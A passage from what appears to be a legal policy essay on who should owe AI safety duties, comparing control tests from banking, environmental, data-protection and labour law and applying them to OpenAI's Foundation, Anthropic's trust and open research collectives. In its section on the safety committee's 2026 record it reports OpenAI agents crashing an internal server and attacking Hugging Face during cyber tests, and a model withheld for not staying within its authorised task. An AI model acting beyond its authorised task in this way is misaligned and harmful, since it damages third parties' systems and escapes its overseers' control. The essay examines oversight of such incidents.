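For safety duties, the test's main weakness is that it identifies who can run a company, even if they have nothing to do with a particular decision. The foundation could control Tern without ever hearing about the water-plant model. The test also depends partly on legal form. The statute defines a company to include associations and most trusts, but not individuals, whose purchases of bank shares come under a separate law. A donor who personally held the foundation's special share would fall outside this definition despite having the same power over Tern's board.

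### Who operates a polluting plant

American environmental law makes whoever operates a polluting facility liable for the clean-up. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court decided when a parent company counts as an operator. The parent, then called CPC, had owned a subsidiary that made chemicals near Muskegon, Michigan. State officials later found thousands of leaking and even exploding drums of waste at the site, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The trial court held CPC liable, largely because CPC had chosen the subsidiary's directors and put its own officials in senior posts there.

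The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. It held that the test is whether the parent ran the plant, not whether it ran the subsidiary. To be an operator, a company must manage, direct or conduct operations that specifically concern pollution, such as the disposal of hazardous waste or decisions about complying with environmental rules. A parent doesn't become an operator by monitoring its subsidiary's performance, supervising its budget or setting general policies, which any parent does.

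The Court said that judges generally presume that people who hold posts at both companies are acting for the subsidiary when they do its business, so a parent is not responsible for everything its officials do there. But G.R.D. Williams, CPC's director of governmental and environmental affairs, had no post at the subsidiary, and the trial court had found that he issued directives on how it should respond to regulators. The Supreme Court thought this might be enough to make CPC an operator and sent the case back for a closer look at what he had done.

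Adapting the test to AI would mean replacing the plant with the model, and pollution with the danger the model poses. The foundation would not become an operator by appointing directors, even if they were also its trustees. If the foundation's safety adviser, who had no post at Tern, told the engineers to skip the water-plant tests, he would be in much the same position as Williams. The volunteers direct releases, so they would count as operators for that purpose even without a legal tie to Tern. Under the Court's reading, even a saboteur who crept into a plant at night to discharge its poisons would have operated it.

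An official applying this test would need emails, meeting minutes, access logs and testimony about who told whom to do what. These are harder to get than a share register, but they are directly relevant to who controlled the decision.

The test misses people who had the power to prevent harm and did nothing. *PPG Industries v. United States* (2020) suggests how the cloud company would fare. Alston & Bird's *Environmental & Land Use Briefing* (2020) describes how the US government regulated chromium production and controlled where the chromium went during the Second World War. A federal appeals court followed *Bestfoods* and held that this control had not made the government an operator of a polluting chromium plant. A cloud company that merely supplied Tern with computers for training could argue the same. Its argument would be weaker for models that it runs for Tern's customers, because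 its own machines produce their harmful answers.

### Who decides how to use personal data

EU data protection law puts most of its duties on the "controller", meaning any person or body that "alone or jointly with others determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that definition in two cases in the summer of 2018 and found unexpected joint controllers in both.

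The earlier case was the CJEU's *Unabhängiges Landeszentrum für Datenschutz Schleswig-Holstein v Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein GmbH* (2018). Wirtschaftsakademie, a German education company, had set up a Facebook page to promote its courses, and Facebook collected data about the page's visitors. The company received only anonymous statistics and had no influence over Facebook's software. The Court nevertheless held it jointly responsible with Facebook, because it had created the page, which gave Facebook the opportunity to collect the data, and had chosen its target audience, which helped determine what Facebook did with the data.

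The CJEU decided *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (2018) five weeks later. The case concerned Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland who took notes on the people they visited, which could include names, addresses, religious beliefs and family circumstances. The religious community said that it didn't require anyone to take notes, never saw them and didn't know who had written them. But it encouraged the preaching, gave members areas to cover and kept records of who preached. Its congregations also kept a list of people who did not want visits. The Court concluded that the community appeared to share control of the notes with its members, but left the Finnish court to check the facts. Shared control did not require the community to have access to the notes, or proof that it had given written instructions.

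Under this reasoning, a person can be a controller if they influence the processing for their own purposes and so help determine why and how it happens. The CJEU added that joint responsibility need not be equal, since people may be involved at different stages and to different degrees. The rulings interpreted a 1995 directive, but Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 5 June 2018, C-210/16, Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein* notes that their principles still apply under the current regulation.

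For an AI law, the test would be who determines why and how a developer trains or releases a model. The volunteers and Tern would share control of the release. The foundation might share it too if, to advance its own mission, it had set up the release programme, recruited the volunteers and encouraged them to publish, even if it never saw a test result. The cloud company would be more like a processor, which under EU law is a body that handles data on a controller's behalf. It would lose that status if it pressed Tern to publish the model so that more customers would rent its computers.

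The evidence for this test is how people organise their work and whose aims the work serves, so it suits groups that write little down much better than *Bestfoods* does. Its weakness is that its limits are unclear. SCL's *Door-to-door Preaching and Classification as a Data Controller* (2018) mentions the "Oprah effect", in which everyone who touches data becomes a controller, though it grants that the Court's position is more nuanced. A donor who paid for Tern's open-science programme and praised it in speeches would have reason to worry about being counted as a controller.

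### When several companies are one employer

American labour law sometimes treats separate companies as a single employer, or "integrated enterprise". In *Radio Union v. Broadcast Service of Mobile* (1965), the Supreme Court endorsed four criteria for this: interrelated operations, common management, centralised control of labour relations, and common ownership. The Alabama radio station in that case was big enough to come under the federal labour board only if its receipts were combined with those of related stations. Courts later used the same criteria to count employees in discrimination cases, because the main federal statute on job discrimination exempts employers with fewer than 15.

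The test is therefore largely a way of counting related businesses together, and a legislator could use it for the same purpose as SB 53's affiliate clause. To adapt it to safety duties, officials would replace control of labour relations with control of safety decisions. They would check payrolls, accounts, organisation charts and safety policies to see whether two bodies share safety staff or need the same person's approval for a release.

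A court might treat the foundation and Tern as one enterprise if they shared a safety team and a finance office as well as directors, but probably not if they shared only directors. The cloud company has its own managers and thousands of other customers, so a court would be unlikely to treat it and Tern as one enterprise, despite its large stake in Tern. The volunteers have no separate business for a court to combine with Tern's.

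No single criterion is decisive, so results are hard to predict. In *Papa v. Katy Industries* (1999), a federal appeals court in Chicago refused to use the four criteria to decide whether a small employer's affiliates should count. It would count them only if the ordinary grounds for piercing the corporate veil existed, if the business had split itself up to avoid the law, or if the parent had directed the discriminatory act. The last ground is very close to the one in *Bestfoods*, although that case involved a different statute.

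Even when the integrated-enterprise test gives a clear result, it doesn't show who made a particular decision. An official who found that Tern and the foundation are one enterprise would know whose money to count, but would still have to find out who told the engineers to skip a test.

### Where the tests disagree

Applied to the release of the water-plant model, the four tests give these answers:

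| Test | Foundation | Cloud company | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank control | Controls Tern | Presumed not to control Tern | Probably not, because they hold no shares and appoint no directors |
| *Bestfoods* | Not an operator merely because it appoints directors | Not an operator merely because it supplies computers | Operators, because they direct the release |
| EU data protection | A joint controller if it organised and encouraged the releases for its own purposes | Probably not, if it only follows Tern's instructions | Joint controllers with Tern |
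| Integrated enterprise | Part of the same enterprise if operations and staff overlap enough | Separate | No separate business to combine |

The bank test and *Bestfoods* lead to opposite conclusions about the foundation and the volunteers. The foundation has control under the bank test because of its power over Tern as a whole, even if it never uses that power. *Bestfoods* instead makes the volunteers responsible because of what they did about one release.

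The bank test's result for the volunteers is less certain than the table suggests. If a court treated them as an association, and the board's habit of following their votes as an understanding that let them direct Tern's core business decisions, the Code of Federal Regulations would presume that they controlled Tern. That would be a strange result for a test designed for investors, and it would treat the nine volunteers as controlling Tern's finances and hiring, which they do not.

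None of the tests clearly covers the cloud company, although it could have stopped the training run in an afternoon. This seems right for a duty to assess the model, which a computing supplier would do badly. It is harder to defend for a duty to stop a run when an official warns of a danger and Tern refuses to act. A legislator who wanted computing suppliers to have that duty would have to name them explicitly, because none of the borrowed definitions would reliably cover them.

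The tests also suit different purposes, so a law can use more than one. Share and voting thresholds are easy to check, so they are a sensible way to decide whom to question first. The *Bestfoods* test is the best fit for assigning the duties themselves because it concerns the dangerous activity. An official could then use the EU approach to divide responsibility among people who had shared a decision, and the integrated-enterprise test to help measure the size of a group. For Tern, an official would question the foundation first but might well place most of the duties for this release on Tern and the volunteers.

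### Vetoes that nobody uses

Tern's board could have vetoed the release but did not. If the law ignored that power, the directors could avoid a duty by never looking at what the volunteers approved. But treating every veto power as full control would require the directors, and anyone else with a right to object, to repeat the volunteers' work.

A reasonable compromise would depend on whether the veto holder knew about the decision in time and could have blocked it without doing more harm than it prevented. If the board received the volunteers' test results ten days before publication, it could have read them and vetoed the release, so it should be held responsible for not doing so. The cloud company may have known nothing about the release. Its only veto was to cut off computing, which would have disconnected all of Tern's customers and might not have stopped the weights from being published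 elsewhere.

The duty can also be smaller than the decision-maker's. The volunteers would have to examine the test results, while the board would only have to consider any serious warning that reached it and record its answer. This would be fairer to the investor with a forgotten veto, who would have no duty until somebody told them about a decision they could block.

### Influence that leaves no record

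The foundation's chair might tell two directors over dinner that the tests can wait. *Bestfoods* would make a claim against the foundation hard to pursue, because a court would start by presuming that the directors were acting for Tern. But the Court said in a footnote that this presumption weakens as conduct departs from normal corporate behaviour. It is weakest when someone with posts at both companies does something plainly bad for the subsidiary but good for the parent. If the directors had voted to skip the tests against the advice of Tern's own lawyers, just before a gala where the foundation hoped to announce the model, a court would have more reason to doubt that they were acting for Tern.

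Under the Federal Reserve's presumptions of control, an investor whose ties to a company reach a certain level has to show that it lacks control. A safety law could similarly presume that a foundation appointing most of a developer's board took part in any decision to skip a required test, unless the foundation could show otherwise. The presumption would sometimes be wrong, so it would be better suited to deciding who must hand over documents than who pays a fine.

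The Jehovah's Witnesses case shows another way to establish control when documents are missing. Nobody produced an order to take notes, but the areas the community assigned and the forms it had once handed out showed how it organised the work. An official could similarly look at who scheduled Tern's releases, who recruited the volunteers and what happened to the last engineer who asked for more time. This works for repeated behaviour, but a single conversation between old friends may leave no pattern, whichever legal test is used.

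### Control so divided that nobody seems to have it

Five of the nine volunteers voted to publish the model. Any one of the five could have stopped the release by switching sides. If the vote had been six to three, no single volunteer could have changed the result. Under a test based only on each person's power to change the outcome, five people would be responsible after the five-to-four vote and nobody would be after a six-to-three vote.

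The law should therefore treat the volunteers as having made the decision together, as the EU courts probably would. It could still expect different things of each volunteer. One who chaired the safety review would have greater duties than one who joined the night before, and those who voted against publishing should not be held responsible for it.

A safety decision can also end up under nobody's control because each group assumes another is handling it. The engineers may assume that the volunteers will commission a test for attacks on water plants, the volunteers may assume that the engineers have already done it, and the board may rely on both. Each group has some control over the release, but nobody has the job of testing. Telling them afterwards that they were jointly responsible does not get the test done before release.

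So the law needs a default. It could give each duty to the registered company unless the people involved had assigned that duty, in writing, to someone with the power and money to perform it. In Tern's case, legal form would then determine who must run the test, and anyone else who used their control to prevent it would also be responsible. The law would need a different default for a developer with no registered body.

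### Investors caught by mistake

The pension fund owns 4 per cent of Tern's ordinary shares and reads its quarterly reports, but nobody wants the fund to assess the water-plant model. Under the bank statute, officials start by presuming that an investor with less than 5 per cent of every class of voting shares has no control. A safety law could include the same presumption.

Larger investors usually negotiate special contractual rights. The bank rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 225.31 Control proceedings* (2023) usefully treat only some of these as signs of control, such as a right to restrict new lines of business or to hire and fire senior managers. Rights to receive financial reports, to be consulted periodically and to hear about important events generally don't count.

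A requirement that the company obey the law doesn't usually count as control either. This is important for AI because if requiring Tern to comply with its safety duties made an investor a controller, the investor's lawyers would advise it to drop the requirement. A right to hear about accidents also shouldn't count. A right to decide whether Tern may delay a release is different because it gives the investor a say in the safety decision itself, however small its shareholding.

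The list would need some adjustment. Bank regulators count a limit on a company's debts as a possible sign of control because it can restrict what managers do. For an AI developer, such a limit will often have nothing to do with safety, but it would matter if it prevented Tern from paying for its tests.

The bank rules include a procedure for correcting mistakes. The Federal Reserve Board sends the investor a preliminary finding and the facts behind it, and the investor normally has 30 days to accept it or contest it in writing. If important facts remain in dispute and the investor asks for a hearing, the Board must hold one or arrange another suitable proceeding. That timetable could work for deciding whether the foundation should owe duties over Tern's future models. It would be far too slow for the volunteers' vote, because nobody can reverse the release once the weights are public.

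## Applying the test to nonprofit-controlled firms

Tern is invented, but OpenAI has a similar structure. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. In October 2025 the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC.

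The Foundation formally controls the company. An official assigning safety duties would also need to know whether that control covers specific decisions about models, and whether the Foundation uses it.

### Owning shares and choosing directors

When the reorganisation closed, the Foundation owned 26 per cent of OpenAI Group, Microsoft owned about 27 per cent, and investors and current and former employees owned the other 47 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. From these figures alone, an official might conclude that nobody controlled the company, or that Microsoft came closest to controlling it.

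The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares called Class N. Under a memorandum of understanding between the nonprofit and the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them, as long as the Foundation holds these shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell its main assets. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26 per cent stake and still control the company's board.

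That stake has probably shrunk already. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, a figure that includes the new money. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates critical of the restructuring, calculates that if all the money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to

26% × (852 − 122) ÷ 852 = 22.3%.

Its power to appoint directors stayed the same.

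The Foundation's power to keep the directors it chose in office is less secure. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted 26 per cent of the shares against a removal, about 90 per cent of the remaining shares would have to support it, compared with two-thirds if the Foundation had sold its shares. Selling would therefore make it easier for investors to dismiss these directors, although the Foundation would still choose their replacements.

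### The safety commitments

OpenAI wanted the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its reorganisation. Both supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit operates in California and is incorporated in Delaware. In return, the attorneys general obtained nearly identical commitments, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises.

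On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Suppose OpenAI had built the water-plant model, and three months of work on better safeguards would cost it $500 million in sales. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the lost sales against the danger, but OpenAI's directors could not. They could still weigh the good an early release might do, such as helping hospitals find flaws in their software, because that is part of the mission of benefiting humanity. The rule excludes profit from the decision but doesn't determine how cautious the directors should be.

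The wording of the mission therefore matters. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026, accuses OpenAI of dropping explicit references to safety from its mission during the restructuring. Delaware's officials, however, say the mission includes the safe development and distribution of the technology. A director would struggle to reconcile ignoring safety with that description.

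The Foundation also has more direct power through its Safety and Security Committee, made up of Foundation directors, which oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. The memorandum calls for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend board meetings and receives the same information as the company's directors.

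A power to halt a release is a veto, so the Foundation has formal control over releases as well as the board. How much further its control extends is unclear, because OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security issue. *Not For Private Gain* traces the details of the committee's powers to an unpublished board document from September 2024. The contract is not public either. An official would need both documents to determine whether the committee could, for example, stop a training run or refuse a military contract.

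The committee should at least be able to get the help it needs, because the company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably requires for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A staff shortage would therefore be a poor excuse for the Foundation if it failed to review a dangerous model.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

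Before these agreements, on 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board used its power to dismiss Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no vote on the board, offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him. Within five days the board had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him then left the board.

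The board had undisputed formal control over who ran OpenAI, but employees and an investor without a vote had enough practical power to reverse its decision. The Foundation's current power to replace directors could be similarly fragile, especially if the staff believed that their shares would lose value under the new directors.

The episode is weaker evidence about control of safety decisions. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that concerns about product safety had not prompted their decision. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Even if she is right, the directors were deciding whether to trust a chief executive rather than whether to release a model.

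A committee with the power to halt a release may be able to use it without a revolt, because halting a release is much less drastic than dismissing a popular chief executive. The employees and Microsoft should not have owed safety duties merely because they brought Altman back. Microsoft should have owed them if it had made its support conditional on the release of a particular model, because it would then have been helping to decide what happened to that model.

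### The same people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and the business advance together. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, describes the arrangement in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) as the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry.

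OpenAI could make a reasonable legal argument for the overlap between its nonprofit and company boards. On safety, directors must put the mission first on either board, so in theory their duties don't conflict. They also learn about the company's plans directly, whereas a separate group of trustees might hear about them late.

But the overlap makes it hard for the Foundation to act as a check. If nine directors approve a risky plan as the company's board, the same nine would have to recognise their mistake when they met as the Foundation's board. They may also have personal reasons to favour the business. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that six of the ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for example, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and two directors who joined in July run banks that are OpenAI customers.

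The Foundation also has a financial interest. It holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. The mission-only rule forbids directors from weighing that interest, but a regulator could rarely prove that a director had done so.

The agreements required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making AI systems act as people intend. He also joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He remains an adviser at the US government's AI testing centre, but in that role he will stay out of all model evaluations and any matters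 concerning OpenAI.

The *OpenAI Report Card* grades this as meeting the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Two directors cannot outvote the other nine, so the appointment does little to separate the boards. It may help the committee more, where Christiano and the chair, Zico Kolter, can challenge the company without also sitting on its board. The committee's other members are all directors of the company.

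### What the committee did in 2026

The best public evidence about the committee comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought over the organisation's change from a charity into a business. The case went to trial in spring 2026, and OpenAI's new structure was still in place that autumn.

Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and that its requests for more information before a final review had caused other delays. He said the company had not resisted. His evidence shows that the committee sometimes has practical control over releases as well as a formal veto. The evidence would be stronger if the public knew which models he meant, how long the delays lasted and whether the company would otherwise have released the models.

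Taylor's testimony was less encouraging. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said the company does the research and "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Since the question was about research, he may not have meant to deny that the nonprofit oversees safety. But the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only that March, and by September Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that any of its staff worked on overseeing the company. Without such staff, the committee's part-time members depend heavily on what managers tell them.

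The attack on Hugging Face shows why that matters. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, days before the agents attacked Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee the investigation.

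If the committee did not know, it had no practical opportunity to stop the tests. If it knew and let them resume, it shares responsibility for that decision. An official could tell which happened only by examining internal reports and minutes.

The timing of a veto also matters. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safeguards for research, use inside the company and use by customers. The delays Kolter described concerned releases, but the July attack happened during testing, before any release, so a veto over release would have come too late.

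In August, OpenAI paused many training and testing jobs involving Astra, a new model, until they met stricter security requirements. In September, it designated Astra its first model with "critical" cyber ability in *Path to Astra*. This meant that, with suitable tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model did not quite meet the standard for staying within its authorised task, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

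These decisions show that OpenAI was willing to give up or delay some business for safety. They are weak evidence of the Foundation's control, because the company's managers could have made them without the committee. Jain did not mention the committee in the published explanation.

OpenAI's written procedures did not clarify the committee's role either. In August the company promised to update its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on when a model is safe enough to release. In September the current version was still the one from April 2025, so it did not reflect the split into two bodies or the committee's power under the agreements to halt a release.

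### Attorneys general as safety regulators

A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors for neglecting its purpose, so an attorney general normally represents the people it is supposed to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice notes that in OpenAI's case, those people are all of humanity.

Charity law lets officials influence the company indirectly, by acting when the Foundation's directors breach their duties to the mission, for example by keeping company directors who undermine it. According to Not For Private Gain, officials could intervene if the safety committee, for commercial reasons, failed to halt a dangerous release. The Foundation's failure to use its powers could itself be the breach, so an official would not have to prove that a Foundation director had secretly instructed an engineer.

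The memorandum makes this supervision more practical. Senior company staff must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in the Class N rights. The state can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. OpenAI's nonprofit form helps because it gives the state an identifiable body with legal duties, and a reason to supervise how that body uses its control.

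These powers go beyond what California can enforce through SB 53. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate safety plan to comply with the law. Not For Private Gain describes it as weaker than the Preparedness Framework, partly because it mostly covers models released outside the company. The restructuring agreements cover development as well as deployment, so they could apply to decisions that the published plan leaves out.

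They are still an uncertain substitute for a safety law. A state notified of a change could not veto it, and might have only three weeks to go to court if it objected. American courts also usually defer to directors who inform themselves and act in good faith. If the committee studied the evidence on the water-plant model carefully and then made a terrible decision, an attorney general might struggle to show that the committee had breached its duties.

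The agreements also depend on who is in office. California and the nonprofit can end their memorandum at any time by written consent, so a later attorney general could agree to release OpenAI from it. The memorandum also binds only OpenAI, so a competitor without a charity in its structure would owe none of these duties, even if it had built the same model.

A stock-market listing would test the arrangement. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reports that OpenAI confidentially submitted its registration documents in June but had not decided when to list. In August its finance chief told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. Most of the Foundation directors voting on whether to weaken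 those powers or rights would also sit on the company's board.

California has since gone beyond supervising the agreements. In November it sued OpenAI and the Foundation, and the suit's public-nuisance claim does not depend on OpenAI's being a charity. If the case reaches a judgment, the court may have to decide whether a nonprofit is responsible for a danger it had the power to prevent.

### Anthropic's trust

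An outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board, but the company is not a charity's subsidiary. The trust, which Anthropic announced in 2023, holds this power through a single Class T share that earns no money. The trust is meant to have five trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors.

Anthropic designed the trust to elect a growing number of directors, so it did not have this majority from the beginning. By October 2026 it had the right to fill four of seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous essay (loops, 2026). One of the four was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. Until the trust filled the vacant seat, its directors did not have a majority of the votes,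 even though it had the formal power to choose a majority of the board.

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. OpenAI's committee has the right to halt a release, but published accounts don't describe the trust as having a similar right. If Anthropic built the water-plant model, the trust would have to work through the directors it elected. Two of them, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee when the company filed to list its shares, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

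Those directors may also consider more factors than OpenAI's can. According to a passage from Anthropic's prospectus quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the structure is meant to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and its public purpose. The published accounts describe no exception requiring directors to ignore profit when they consider safety.

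It is harder to establish who can change the trust, because its governing agreement is not public. In 2023 Anthropic said that sufficiently large majorities of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Before the listing, the company's charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required both the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. In the essay, loops presumes that the unpublished agreement sets out how the trust can be dissolved.

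Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* in October 2026, beginning the listing that gave its founders their majority of the general votes. Each founder has one vote on how to use that majority. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees, who run the company, can together overrule the trust that is supposed to check them.

The founders' power could eventually end. If the group includes fewer than three of them for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share and the employees' special shares disappear, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. An official who assigned duties by control would then have to check again who controls Anthropic, even if its legal form stayed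 the same.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it can choose | All | A majority |
| Direct power over a release | Its safety committee can halt one | None described publicly |
| What company directors may consider on safety | Only the mission | Profit, people affected and the public purpose |
| Who can weaken its powers | The Foundation's board, after notifying officials | Founders and employees together, as thezvi reads the filing |

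### Who would owe the duty

A rule based on legal form would usually place the duty on OpenAI Group or Anthropic, the companies that develop the models, and neither the Foundation nor the trust would have that duty.

A rule based on formal control could treat the power to choose most directors as enough, as American banking law does. Both the Foundation and the trust would then owe duties. If the rule instead required power over the model itself, only the Foundation would clearly owe them, because its committee can halt a release.

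Showing practical control requires evidence about each decision. The committee had such control when it delayed releases, but it may have known nothing about the tests in July.

| Decision | Legal form | Formal control | Practical control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays a release at the committee's request | OpenAI Group | OpenAI Group and the Foundation | OpenAI Group and the Foundation |
| OpenAI resumes cyber tests on 7 July | OpenAI Group | OpenAI Group, and the Foundation if its approval right covers tests | The managers who resumed them, and the Foundation if its committee knew and could object |
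| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI Group | OpenAI Group and the Foundation | The company's managers, on the public evidence |
| Anthropic releases a model | Anthropic | Anthropic, and the trust if choosing most directors is enough | Anthropic's managers and any directors who took part |

Practical control is useful for deciding who was at fault after an accident, but it is a poor basis for a duty to review a model beforehand. If that duty followed practical control, the committee could avoid responsibility by remaining ignorant. The Foundation's formal veto is a better basis because the Foundation knows it has the veto and can demand the information and staff needed to use it.

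### A duty for the nonprofit

The Foundation should therefore owe its own safety duty, but a narrower one than the company's. The company would still test its models, secure them and report accidents. It would also have to send the committee its test results and any serious warnings early enough for the committee to act. The Foundation would have to keep enough qualified staff to examine what it received, decide whether to use its veto and record its reasons.

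Most directors sit on both boards, so the second approval could become a formality. But they would have to explain in a separate record why the release served the mission, and a regulator could compare that explanation with the warnings they had received. The record would also give Kolter and Christiano a reason to insist on seeing the evidence.

A more serious objection is that the duty might discourage developers from giving nonprofits real power. If a veto brings legal responsibility and a right to appoint directors does not, a new developer's lawyers would recommend the trust over the committee. The law could reduce that incentive by imposing a smaller duty on any body that chooses most of a developer's directors. Anthropic's trust would not have to assess each model, but if it received credible evidence that the directors it had elected were ignoring a grave danger, it would have to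 consider replacing them and record its decision.

Fining a charity also takes money from the people it is supposed to help. If a nonprofit neglects its duty, a court order to hire qualified staff or replace committee members would often make more sense. Fining the company would still be appropriate if it hid the evidence from the committee.

In July, such a duty would have required OpenAI to tell the committee about the suspicious activity and the crashed server before resuming the tests. The committee might still have allowed the tests to continue, but it would have known what had happened and had to give its reasons.

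## Applying the test to unincorporated groups and decentralised training

OpenAI and Anthropic are companies, so officials have a legal entity to contact. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI on a chat server in July 2020, and it had no legal form until it became a nonprofit in early 2023. In the meantime, its members published a large set of training data and several open-weight language models, including GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters.

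At EleutherAI, the people doing the work made most of the decisions. Ben Wang wrote the code for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and trained it in 2021, with advice from Aran Komatsuzaki, who had proposed the project. Leahy publicly defended the group's policy of releasing its models. Companies owned the computers the group used. Google lent the processors for GPT-J through a programme for researchers, the cloud company CoreWeave supplied those for GPT-NeoX-20B, and Hugging Face hosted the weights.

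BigScience was much larger, with more than a thousand researchers in a workshop that ran from 2021 to 2022 and produced BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. BigScience described itself as an open collaboration, not an incorporated body. Its working groups debated the data, design and licence, and a small engineering team centred on Hugging Face employees ran the training. Two French public bodies, CNRS and GENCI, gave the project about €3 million worth of time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. Hugging Face helped start the workshop and hosted the finished model.

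An official looking for who controlled BLOOM would therefore have found several registered bodies. The supercomputer's operators could have stopped the run, and Hugging Face could have refused to publish the weights. Under the European Commission's later guidelines on consortia, Hugging Face would probably have been the provider, because it coordinated the work. EleutherAI had no such coordinator. CoreWeave could have cut off access to the computers, but the people who understood the model and chose to release it were individuals on a chat server.

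Neither group would have owed duties under today's American state laws. BLOOM's training on 366 billion tokens took about 4 × 10²³ operations, less than 0.5 per cent of California's threshold.

### Control in a group without officers

*The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, Jo Freeman's early-1970s essay about the American women's movement, argues that no group lacks a structure for long. If members refuse to appoint officers, they only make it harder to see who is in charge. In the groups Freeman knew, it was usually a circle of friends who were in charge. They talked between meetings, listened to one another more than to other members, and often settled a question before the group discussed it. The other members couldn't remove them, because nobody had appointed them.

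Freeman also noticed that journalists who wanted a spokesperson picked one themselves, and the public then assumed she spoke for a movement that had never chosen her. An official could make the same mistake by writing to whichever of the forty volunteers who trained the water-plant model has the most followers. That person might have had no say in the release.

Freeman drew on her own experience rather than a survey, and the groups she described had no cloud accounts. In an online group, someone must have the password to the rented computers and permission to change the code or upload the weights, though these may be different people. An official can often identify them from server logs. Friends who persuade them in private messages are harder to find because their influence leaves no such record.

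Her remedy was for groups to delegate specific tasks openly and make the people who accept them answer to the rest of the group. A safety law could encourage this by letting the volunteers name someone to test the model, provided that person has access to it and the power to delay its release. If they named nobody, the duty would fall on those who had made the decision.

### Suing an organisation through a chat box

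American courts have had to identify defendants in groups designed to have none. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) makes decisions through software on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers. Holders of the organisation's digital tokens use them to vote, and blockchain programs called smart contracts can carry out the results.

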